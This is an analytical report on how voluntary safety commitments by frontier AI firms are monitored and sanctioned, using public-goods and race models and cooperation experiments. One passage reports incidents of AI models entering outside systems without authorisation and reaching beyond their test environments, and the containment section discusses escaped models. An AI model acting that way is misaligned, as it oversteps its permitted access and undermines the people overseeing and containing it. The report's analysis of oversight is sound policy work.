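# Monitoring and sanctioning voluntary safety investment by large AI firms

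## What AI firms have promised on safety, and who checks

A few well-funded companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models in the industry. They also put money, staff time and compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models) into making their systems less dangerous. Much of this safety investment rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required the firm to make. A court or regulator may still attach consequences to breaking them. Monitoring a commitment means checking whether the firm keeps it, and sanctioning means penalizing the firm if it does not.

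### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent commitment at the end of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (also called SpaceXAI or SpaceX in news reports) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

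Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord, which centers on four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies to discuss implementation, and Reuters (2026) reported the resulting dates.

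| Layer | What each firm promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the firm fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
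| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and see that the firm fixes what they find | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The clause on hacking follows recent incidents at AI firms. Mascellino noted that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

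The Accord contains no penalties and is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, added that the companies understand they have to police themselves. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the December dates as binding but reported that it is unknown whether a firm that misses one will face repercussions. The White House wording that Reuters quoted does not support calling the commitments binding, especially the one on the board committee, which the companies will only "aim" to convene.

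The firm chooses who checks it at each of the four layers. The internal team and the external auditor report to a committee of the firm's own board, and no layer requires the firm to publish the findings. On 4 October, Trump announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its announced tasks, which do not include inspecting companies, are to coordinate federal policy, consult industry and the public, and write a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

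It is also unclear how much the Accord adds to what the firms were already doing. The law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that many AI developers already have internal safety teams, so a signatory may be able to meet the December deadline with its existing team. The firm also described a wave of state laws on transparency plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. Where a state already requires an audit, a promise to have one is no longer voluntary in practice. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law over time. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warned may raise antitrust concerns.

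### Earlier commitments and the Dumfries House Principles

The Accord follows several earlier sets of promises:

- the White House voluntary AI commitments, July 2023
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit, May 2024
- the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025

The newest set is the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that they grew out of confidential discussions after a September meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited AI executives. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the ten principles require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control. They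 also require that humans make any decision to kill or convict a person, or to deny someone care or liberty.

Accounts differ on whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reported that the companies helped to draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. It also reported that the text includes no enforcement and no duty to report. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but its account fits the launch statement, in which the organisers said they did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Even if the companies did sign, a principle such as "safe by design" would give an outsider little to check.

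### Inputs, procedures and outcomes

Safety promises fall into three kinds, and an outsider needs different evidence for each.

- Inputs are the resources a firm commits: money, compute or staff. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A promise like this, with a stated amount or share, is a spending pledge.
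- Procedures are steps a firm will carry out, such as tests, audits and reports. Under the White House commitments of 2023, whose text appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses.
- Outcomes are results, or limits on risk. A firm might promise to release no model above a stated level of risk. Anthropic's chief executive made a broader promise of this kind when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

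The Accord is almost entirely procedural. None of its layers specifies a budget, a headcount or an amount of compute, and none sets a level of risk at which a firm must withhold a model. Only one clause goes beyond procedure. It promises controls to ensure that models do not hack other systems, a result that an outsider could in principle observe.

The 2023 commitments are much the same. The companies listed dangers that red-teaming should cover, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They also promised to advance AI safety research, but gave no amount. The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* counted 16 signatories by late 2024 and found no explicit rules in the text. It also noted that it was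 unclear whether the companies had done the work only because of the pledge.

Procedures probably dominate joint documents because firms of very different sizes can adopt them, and because an outsider can often check them with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a team exists. But a firm can complete a procedure and change nothing. The blogger thezvi made this objection in December 2026 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that the major developers already test their models before release, and that neither the tests nor an audit of them need have any "teeth".

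Outcome promises come closer to what the public cares about, but so far the firms themselves judge whether the conditions are met. Anthropic would stop if its own view changed, and thezvi complained that Amodei had not explained why he expects to notice in time. OpenAI declared in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than build it in a way that gives up human control. It also proposed a version that is easier to check, in which developers would agree on successive capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. No rival is yet bound by this proposal for common standards.

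Firms talk about what they put into safety, but usually without numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI risks. Nobody could show that Anthropic had fallen short of this, because the phrase doesn't specify an amount.

### Why each firm watches the others

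In their 2023 commitments, the companies said red-teaming was essential for successful products, public confidence and guarding against national security threats. The firm that pays for the testing keeps most of the benefit to its products. But protection against a biological weapons attack is what economists call a public good, because it reaches everyone, including rival firms that paid nothing towards it.

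Safety is a public good, so a firm can free ride by investing less itself while benefiting from other firms' investment. The temptation is considerable in AI because a firm cannot use the same compute for safety research and for training its next product at the same time. Amodei acknowledged in September that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom".

He also described an opposing pressure. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote in November that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm's influence. Thezvi thought the effect was real but argued that Anthropic's strategy also leads its rivals to race towards more powerful systems.

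Many people and firms practise conditional cooperation, which means they contribute as long as they can see enough others contributing. In a November 2026 statement, OpenAI described the difficulty of acting without that information. It said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its pause as a sacrifice, and it did pause without that knowledge. Its complaint is still good evidence that firms find caution harder to justify when they cannot see their rivals' conduct.

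Rivals, journalists and governments can supply the missing knowledge by monitoring firms, often using only what the firms choose to disclose. OpenAI, for example, chose to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, even though the figures are commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. The figures help outsiders track how capable OpenAI's models are becoming, but not what the company spends on safety.

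An audit is narrower and more demanding than ordinary monitoring. An outside body tests a particular claim against evidence, such as accounts, computer logs or test records, so it needs access that ordinary monitoring does not. Anthropic has gone somewhat beyond a one-off audit by working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to the firm, although thezvi reported that they have less access than employees do.

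A sanction is any penalty that others impose on a firm for breaking its promise, such as a fine, a lost contract, or a safety researcher's decision to work elsewhere. Rivals can also respond by dropping their own restraint. This requires no regulator or contract, but it harms the public as well as the offender because it makes everyone less safe.

### What a stated amount adds

Most existing commitments concern procedures, so most of the evidence on whether AI firms keep their word does too. Promises about money, compute and staff still matter, because a commitment to a procedure doesn't specify how much effort a firm must put into it. One company could satisfy the Accord's second layer by forming an internal team of five employees by 31 December, and another by forming a team of five hundred.

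A conditional cooperator has to judge whether its rivals are contributing enough, and it can also compare two spending percentages more easily than two testing programmes, provided that both firms count the same things. A firm may take large risks for years without an accident, so a promise to avoid disaster can look sound until it fails, whereas an auditor could examine spending every quarter.

Higher spending does not guarantee safety. A firm can waste its safety budget or meet a pledge by relabelling existing work as safety work, and a well-run team may achieve more than a larger one. These are good reasons not to rely on spending pledges alone, and they make the exact terms of a pledge important. OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered a fifth of the compute the company had secured by that July. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company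 brought new data centres into use.

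## Why a few large firms spend too little on shared safety

Economists study free riding with public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay towards a benefit they all share.

### A game with five firms

Suppose five firms have 100 each and decide once, at the same time, how much of it to spend on safety. Each unit spent prevents 2 units of losses, which the five firms would have shared equally. The firm that spends the unit gets back 0.4 (2 divided by 5), and each of its four rivals gains 0.4 without paying. If a firm spends *x* and the five firms spend *X* in total, it ends up with 100 − *x* + 0.4*X*.

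| What the firms do | A firm that spends 100 ends with | A firm that spends nothing ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All five spend everything | 200 | – |
| Four spend everything, one spends nothing | 160 | 260 |
| One spends everything, four spend nothing | 40 | 140 |
| Nobody spends | – | 100 |

A firm is better off by 60 if it keeps its money, whatever the others do. It ends with 260 instead of 200 if its four rivals spend everything, and with 100 instead of 40 if they spend nothing. So all five keep their money and end with 100 each, although they could have had 200 each if all had spent everything. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

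Even a firm that was certain what its rivals would spend on shared safety would keep its own money, so monitoring alone doesn't help here. Monitoring becomes useful when firms can respond to what they learn, for example because they will face the same choice again or because someone penalizes a firm that held back.

Real AI firms do spend money on safety, which the example can explain if some measures prevent much more loss than others. A firm that bears a fifth of the losses will pay for any measure that prevents more than 5 in losses for each 1 spent, because its share of the benefit then exceeds the cost. The five firms together would gain from any measure that prevents more than 1 for each 1 spent, but no firm will pay alone for those that prevent between 1 and 5. A firm can therefore have a substantial safety budget and still spend too little.

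The example also leaves out losses to the public. If half of the prevented losses would have fallen on people outside the industry, the five firms together would save only 1 for each 1 they spent, so they would gain nothing even from an agreement that everyone kept. Cooperation can stop firms from free riding on each other, but it does not make them account for the harm they might do to others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms choosing how fast to develop AI. In that model, slowing down to a safe pace would be easier to sustain if the firms treated any of society's losses as their own.

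### Fewer firms and unequal firms

The problem shrinks as the number of firms falls. With three firms, each gets back 0.67 for every unit it spends, so it still loses money by spending. With two, each gets back 1 and does equally well whether it spends the money or keeps it.

Unequal losses can also increase safety spending. Suppose one of the five firms bears 60 per cent of the losses, perhaps because it has the most customers, and the other four bear 10 per cent each. The large firm gets back 1.2 for each unit it spends, so it spends all of its 100 even if nobody else contributes, and ends with 120. Its rivals get back only 0.2 per unit, so they spend nothing and also end with 120.

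A firm will generally pay alone if its share of the benefit is larger than the ratio of the cost to the total benefit, which is one half in this example. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but each is big enough for the others to notice whether it contributes. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes, and members do so only if someone rewards or punishes them individually. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* traces the study of burden-sharing in alliances to the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser. In an alliance like NATO, the largest member tends to pay more than its share because the smaller ones have little reason to add to what it already provides.

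The developers of frontier models probably form an intermediate group. There are few of them, but no single firm would be likely to bear more than half of the damage from a serious AI accident. Theory does not settle whether a group like this will cooperate. That depends partly on what the members can see of each other's efforts. A firm can see whether a rival publishes safety research or delays a model, but it usually can't see the rival's safety budget.

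Unequal firms may also disagree about which pledge is fair. If all five firms in the unequal example spent everything, the large one would end with 600 and the others with 100 each, no more than they would have had if nobody had spent anything. A pledge of the same percentage for every firm is therefore attractive only if the firms have similar amounts to lose.

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

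In the five-firm game each contribution adds to the total, but not all safety work combines this way. Varian credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with analysing three ways individual efforts can combine, and illustrates them with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of all its builders (the sum) or on its lowest point (the weakest link). If a city has several walls and only the highest matters, its safety depends on that wall (the best shot).

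| How efforts combine | Result if five firms contribute 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 | Safety work that roughly fits | Whom to monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 150 | Shared research, such as published test methods | The firms able to contribute most |
| Weakest link | 10 | Containment, such as stopping models from breaking into other systems | The least careful firm |
| Best shot | 50 | A single breakthrough, such as a reliable way to control very capable AI | The firm most likely to succeed |

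For shared research, a shortfall at a small firm matters little if the industry's total is high. Varian finds that when each firm's cost per unit of effort is constant, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. That firm may not have the lowest cost, so he would impose the penalty for a failure on whichever party can reduce the risk at the lowest cost.

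The order in which firms commit can also matter. If the firm that values safety most announces its spending first, it may choose to spend nothing and leave safety to a rival that values it less and will spend less on it. For the two-player case, Varian advises having the less interested party move first.

Firms have a better reason to cooperate on containment. Suppose that safety improves only when all five firms raise their spending together, and that one unit from each firm prevents a total of 10 in losses. Each firm then gets back 2 for every 1 it spends, as long as it does not spend more than its lowest-spending rival. If its rivals all spend 50, it will want to spend 50 too, but if one of them spends nothing, its own money is wasted. Firms are not tempted to free ride, but they need to know that the others are keeping up. A public commitment by one firm can help, because the others gain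 by matching it.

AI containment is partly a weakest-link problem, in which safety depends on the firm that makes the least effort. Monitoring therefore has to cover every firm with dangerous models, including those that did not sign the Accord. Varian finds that a standard of care works for weakest-link problems. Under this rule, a firm pays for a failure only if its own effort fell short of the standard. The other firms' efforts also matter for containment, because two escaped models are worse than one, and an escape from the firm with the most capable models would probably do the most damage.

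When a safety problem needs only a single breakthrough, it is efficient for one firm to do the research and share the result. An outsider should ask whether the most promising firm is doing that research and whether it will publish what it finds. If five firms pledged equal spending, they could end up paying for the same work five times. But some duplication is worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will succeed, because several attempts make it more likely that at least one does.

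In experiments, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, as theory predicted. They also noted that people free ride far less than traditional theory suggests. The experiments did not involve AI firms, but they give some reason to expect voluntary commitments to work better for containment than for a search for one breakthrough.

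### Competition to be first

In the five-firm game, a firm that spends on safety loses only the money, but in a race it may also lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
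2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity towards each other. If *e* is 1, a team dislikes losing as much as it dislikes a disaster.

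Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level and *e* is enmity. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), or teams choose complete safety if μ/(*en*) is above 1. With five teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, it would be 20 per cent.

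The formulas give these chances of disaster for a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and such a team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more recent model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its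 resources towards speed.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability. If all capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, so it takes large risks when a rival is close behind. This is not necessarily an argument against monitoring safety spending, because the teams in the model learn about each other's capabilities, not each other's precautions. An auditor could confirm that a firm spent what it had promised on safety without revealing how advanced its models are. The perplexity figures that OpenAI publishes are closer to the kind of information that Armstrong and colleagues worried about.

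According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found the opposite in another model, where hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. Real firms adjust their plans all the time, and they already learn a good deal about rivals' capabilities from released products. For them, the benefit of being able to respond probably outweighs the danger of knowing too much. But that does not guarantee restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally capable firms pause only while their capabilities are not too far ahead of what is safe, and they race beyond that point.

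### What would make cooperation worthwhile

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make firms more likely to cooperate on safety. All three were at OpenAI at the time, so they were writing about their own industry. The numbers from the five-firm game illustrate each factor.

| Factor | In the five-firm game | What could improve it |
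|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability that the others spend | Evidence that rivals keep their promises |
| Shared upside | 200 if everyone spends | Safety research that benefits every firm more |
| Low exposure | 40 for a firm that spends alone | A right to stop if the others do not pay |
| Low advantage | 260 for a firm that lets the others pay | A penalty, or customers who leave |
| Shared downside | 100 if nobody spends | Better awareness of how bad an accident would be |

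A firm may hold back from spending on shared safety even if it trusts its rivals to spend. Suppose it believes that its rivals will all spend with probability *p* and will otherwise all hold back. Its expected payoff is 40 + 160*p* if it spends and 100 + 160*p* if it holds back, so it does better by holding back whatever the value of *p*. Now suppose that a firm loses 80 if it holds back while the others spend, because customers and staff leave. The expected payoff from holding back falls to 100 + 80*p*, so the firm does better by spending if *p* is above 75 per cent. Monitoring can then change the firm's decision, for instance by raising its estimate of *p* from 60 to 80 per cent.

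Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading firms are close together, because the gain from cutting corners is larger. They give the example of OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before it did. The promise concerned conduct, set no budget, and left room for argument about which projects qualified. They also acknowledge that, in practice, firms can invest in safety to different degrees rather than simply cooperate or defect, and that it may not be clear whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

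Some safety efforts can succeed if enough firms contribute, even if others do not. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models an agreement that succeeds if the share of people who cooperate reaches a threshold. If it fails, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. Suppose five firms have 100 each and can each contribute 10, and that unless at least three contribute, there is a 50 per cent chance that all five lose everything. If exactly two others contribute, a firm should too, because it gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 50. If three already contribute, a fourth gains nothing by joining them. So the firms may settle into a stable arrangement in which three contribute and two free ride, but they may also get stuck with nobody contributing.

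LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 people, in groups of up to 20, who tended to copy whoever was doing better. Cooperation was most likely when it demanded little of each person, when groups were small, and when people believed that failure was likely and its consequences severe. Needing fewer cooperators also helped, but cooperation could fail even when it demanded little. LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that small groups should agree on modest policies one at a time, because each extra demand in a package gives people another reason to refuse it.

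The results concern ethics guidelines, which mostly govern conduct, so they apply to spending pledges only by analogy. The model also assumes that people who say they will cooperate do so, which a monitor of AI firms would have to verify. It relies on people copying cooperation they see succeed in other groups, but the frontier AI industry is more like a single small group, with few others to learn from. The finding about perceived risk probably applies best to AI firms, since a firm that thinks an AI disaster is unlikely has little reason to pay to prevent one, whatever the actual danger.

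### Customers, liability and reputation

One objection to all these models is that firms already have selfish reasons to make AI safe. Customers prefer reliable products, people who suffer harm can sue, and an accident can ruin a firm's reputation. Askell and colleagues accept that these incentives exist and add that people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

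In the five-firm game, a firm gets back 0.4 for each unit it spends. If happier customers and fewer lawsuits were worth another 0.3 per unit, it would get back 0.7 and still spend nothing. If they were worth 0.7, it would get back 1.1 and spend everything, and the dilemma would disappear. These private benefits may therefore be large enough to remove the dilemma for some kinds of safety work but not others.

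The argument that competition pushes firms to invest in safety is most convincing for faults that customers notice. A business that buys a coding assistant will soon find out if it deletes files, and can switch to a competitor. But the business can't easily tell how much work the developer did to stop the model from helping someone build a weapon, and it may not want to pay much for protection that mostly benefits strangers. Askell and colleagues compare this to a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

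Liability can cover harm to strangers, but only up to what the firm and its insurer can pay. Suppose an uninsured firm worth 100 could cause an accident costing 1,000, and could spend 5 to make the accident one percentage point less likely. The precaution would save society 10 on average but save the firm only 1, because the firm can't lose more than it has, so the firm doesn't spend the 5. This gap is widest for catastrophes. Courts also can award damages only after the harm has happened.

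Reputation has a similar weakness because the industry's good name is partly a public good. A disaster at one firm could lead to strict rules for the whole industry, so careful firms would suffer for a careless firm's mistake.

Even a firm that risks losing everything may be tempted to hurry. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game, taken from Domingos and Han, in which unsafe development moves a company forward by 1.5 steps per round and safe development by 1. Over an average race of nine rounds, that is 13.5 steps compared with 9. A company that has often chosen the unsafe option may lose all its winnings at the end, but in any single round the unsafe option has the higher payoff. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety may be somewhat profitable but argues that fierce competition can distort the calculation. But being first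 is not always an advantage. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and where that is true, firms have less reason to cut corners.

AI firms have good business reasons to pay for reliability, but much less reason to pay for research that helps their rivals or for protection against disasters whose damages they could not cover. A spending pledge would add the most in those two areas, and could add very little if a firm could meet it with work its customers already pay for.

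## What monitoring conditional cooperation needs

Firms that set their safety budgets repeatedly can cooperate conditionally, but only if they find out what their rivals are doing.

### Matching what others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, tested directly whether people cooperate conditionally. They put 44 non-economics students at the University of Zurich in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a joint project, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each group member. A student therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, just as a firm loses 0.6 for each unit it spends in the five-firm game.

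Each student made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. They chose an ordinary contribution and filled in a table with how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group to contribute according to the table, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three had given 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6, so the fourth student gave the amount they had entered for 6.

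Any line of the table could cost a student real money, so the students had a reason to fill it in honestly. They also knew they would play only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A purely selfish student would have entered zero on every line.

Thirteen students (30 per cent) did so. Half of the 44 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, but only four of these matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others' average, which Fischbacher and colleagues called a "self-serving bias". Another six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

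Conditional cooperators made their ordinary contributions without knowing what the others would give. They gave 8.4 of their 20 tokens on average, so as a group they were willing to start before they had proof that the others would contribute.

### Why contributions decline

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) asked 140 students to fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds of the ordinary game. A computer reshuffled the groups every round. The students learned their group's total after each round and earned a bonus for accurately predicting what the others would give.

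| Type of student | 2001 (44 students) | 2010 (140 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | 30% | 23% |
| Matches up to a point, then gives less | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens a round, with a decline in all six sessions. This could have happened because the students became more pessimistic about each other or because they matched each other's contributions only partly. To test this, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds. Contributions stayed close to 8 tokens when simulated players exactly matched what they expected from the others, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when the players gave what the students' own tables and expectations implied. Incomplete matching therefore lowered contributions, and the students lowered their expectations in response.

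The average table shows how fast this can happen. In it, a student gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token that the others give on average. If everyone starts at 8 tokens and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, everyone gives 4.4 tokens in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth, and contributions settle near 1.7. The students' actual contributions fell more slowly, partly because after each round they moved their expectations only about 40 per cent of the way towards what they had just seen.

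Free riders speed up the decline, but it also happens without them. The students received prompt and accurate information about their group's total, and cooperation still decayed. Monitoring therefore can't sustain spending if every member aims slightly below the average. Five firms might each start by spending 10 per cent of their budgets on safety, then every year spend nine-tenths of what their rivals averaged the year before. After five years each would be spending 5.9 per cent, although it could have claimed throughout that it was nearly keeping up with the industry.

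A pledge to spend a fixed share avoids this problem, because the target does not fall when rivals spend less. Cooperation can also recover after a lapse. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an earlier experiment by James Andreoni in which it recovered after a restart.

### From students to firms

These experiments provide little direct evidence about companies. The students were anonymous and risked small sums, so they probably matched mainly out of a sense of fairness or a dislike of being exploited. Such motives may be weak in an AI company, which risks billions and answers to investors. An AI company also deals with the same few rivals for years, so its reputation and future dealings probably give it a strong motive to match, but the experiments excluded both to isolate what people prefer.

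Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, surveyed the wider literature and also found many conditional cooperators and a significant fraction of free riders. The evidence includes both laboratory and field studies, but it concerns individuals rather than firms. A chief executive who wants to reciprocate may not be able to persuade the board to pay for it.

The self-serving bias probably carries over to firms, and may even be worse there. A student can't dispute how many tokens someone gave, but a firm that decides for itself what counts as safety spending can report matching its rivals while actually spending less on safety.

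An agreement that works only if every firm wants to reciprocate is fragile. If each of five firms were as likely to free ride as a student in these experiments, the chance that none of them would do so would be between 17 and 27 per cent, although firms aren't random draws from a student population. Differences between firms also make cooperation harder. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite several experiments in which groups reached the best joint outcome less often when their members valued the public good differently.

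A firm with no sense of fairness may still keep its promise to rivals it expects to meet again, because they would stop cooperating if they caught it cheating. Whether this threat works depends on how soon they would catch it.

### How quickly rivals must learn of a breach

Suppose the five firms play their game every quarter. All of them spend everything on safety until they discover that somebody has cheated, and then all of them stop for good. Four quantities matter:

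- *R* is what each firm earns in a quarter when everyone spends, which is 200.
- *T* is what a cheating firm earns while the others still spend, which is 260.
- *P* is what each firm earns when nobody spends, which is 100.
- δ (delta) is the weight a firm puts on the next quarter compared with this one, between 0 and 1.

A firm that expects the competition to last many years has a δ close to 1. A firm that thinks one company may soon win has a lower δ, because there may be no later quarters in which to benefit from its rivals' cooperation. If we ignore interest, a δ of 0.95 means a 5 per cent chance each quarter that the game ends.

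Let *L* be the detection lag, the number of quarters in which a firm can cheat before its rivals learn of it and respond. The condition for honesty then follows in three steps:

1. An honest firm earns *R* every quarter, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total.
2. A cheating firm earns *T* for *L* quarters and *P* afterwards, which is worth [*T*(1 − δ^*L*) + *P*δ^*L*]/(1 − δ).
3. Honesty pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to δ^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

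The top of the fraction is what the firm gains each quarter by cheating (60), and the bottom is how much its payoff drops when its rivals find out (160). So δ^*L* must be at least 0.375.

| Weight on the next quarter (δ) | Chance each quarter that the game ends | Longest lag at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 19 quarters |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9 quarters |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4 quarters |
| 0.7 | 30% | 2 quarters |
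| 0.5 | 50% | 1 quarter |

With a δ of 0.95, honesty would still have the higher payoff even if rivals took almost five years to discover a breach. With a δ of 0.7, they would have to discover it within six months. An annual report would then come too late, because a firm that started cheating at the beginning of the year would go unnoticed for four quarters and get a total payoff of 739, compared with 667 for staying honest. If its rivals found out after two quarters, cheating would bring it only 605. If δ is below 0.375, even a lag of one quarter is too long.

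Nobody can observe δ directly, and each firm has its own. Monitoring has to be fast enough to deter the firm that most expects the race to end soon, since that firm has the most to gain from cheating. One sign that the time available may be short is Anthropic's warning to investors in October 2026 that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

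Anthropic already publishes some information roughly as often as a low δ would require. A safety framework is a firm's published policy on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them. In its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures only about once a year. With a δ of 0.7, the risk reports could arrive in time, but the review would come too late. Neither would reveal a cut in the safety budget unless the cut affected the risks or procedures they cover.

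The longest tolerable lag also depends on the size of the retaliation. Suppose a firm cheats by spending 90 instead of 100. If its rivals respond by cutting their own spending to 90, the gain from cheating and the loss on discovery both shrink in proportion, so the longest tolerable lag is still two quarters at a δ of 0.7. If they respond by spending nothing, the tolerable lag rises to eight quarters. But small shortfalls are the hardest to detect reliably, and rivals may be unwilling to abandon a valuable agreement over one.

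Having fewer firms helps a little. With three firms instead of five and the same benefit per unit of spending, the longest lag at a δ of 0.7 is three quarters.

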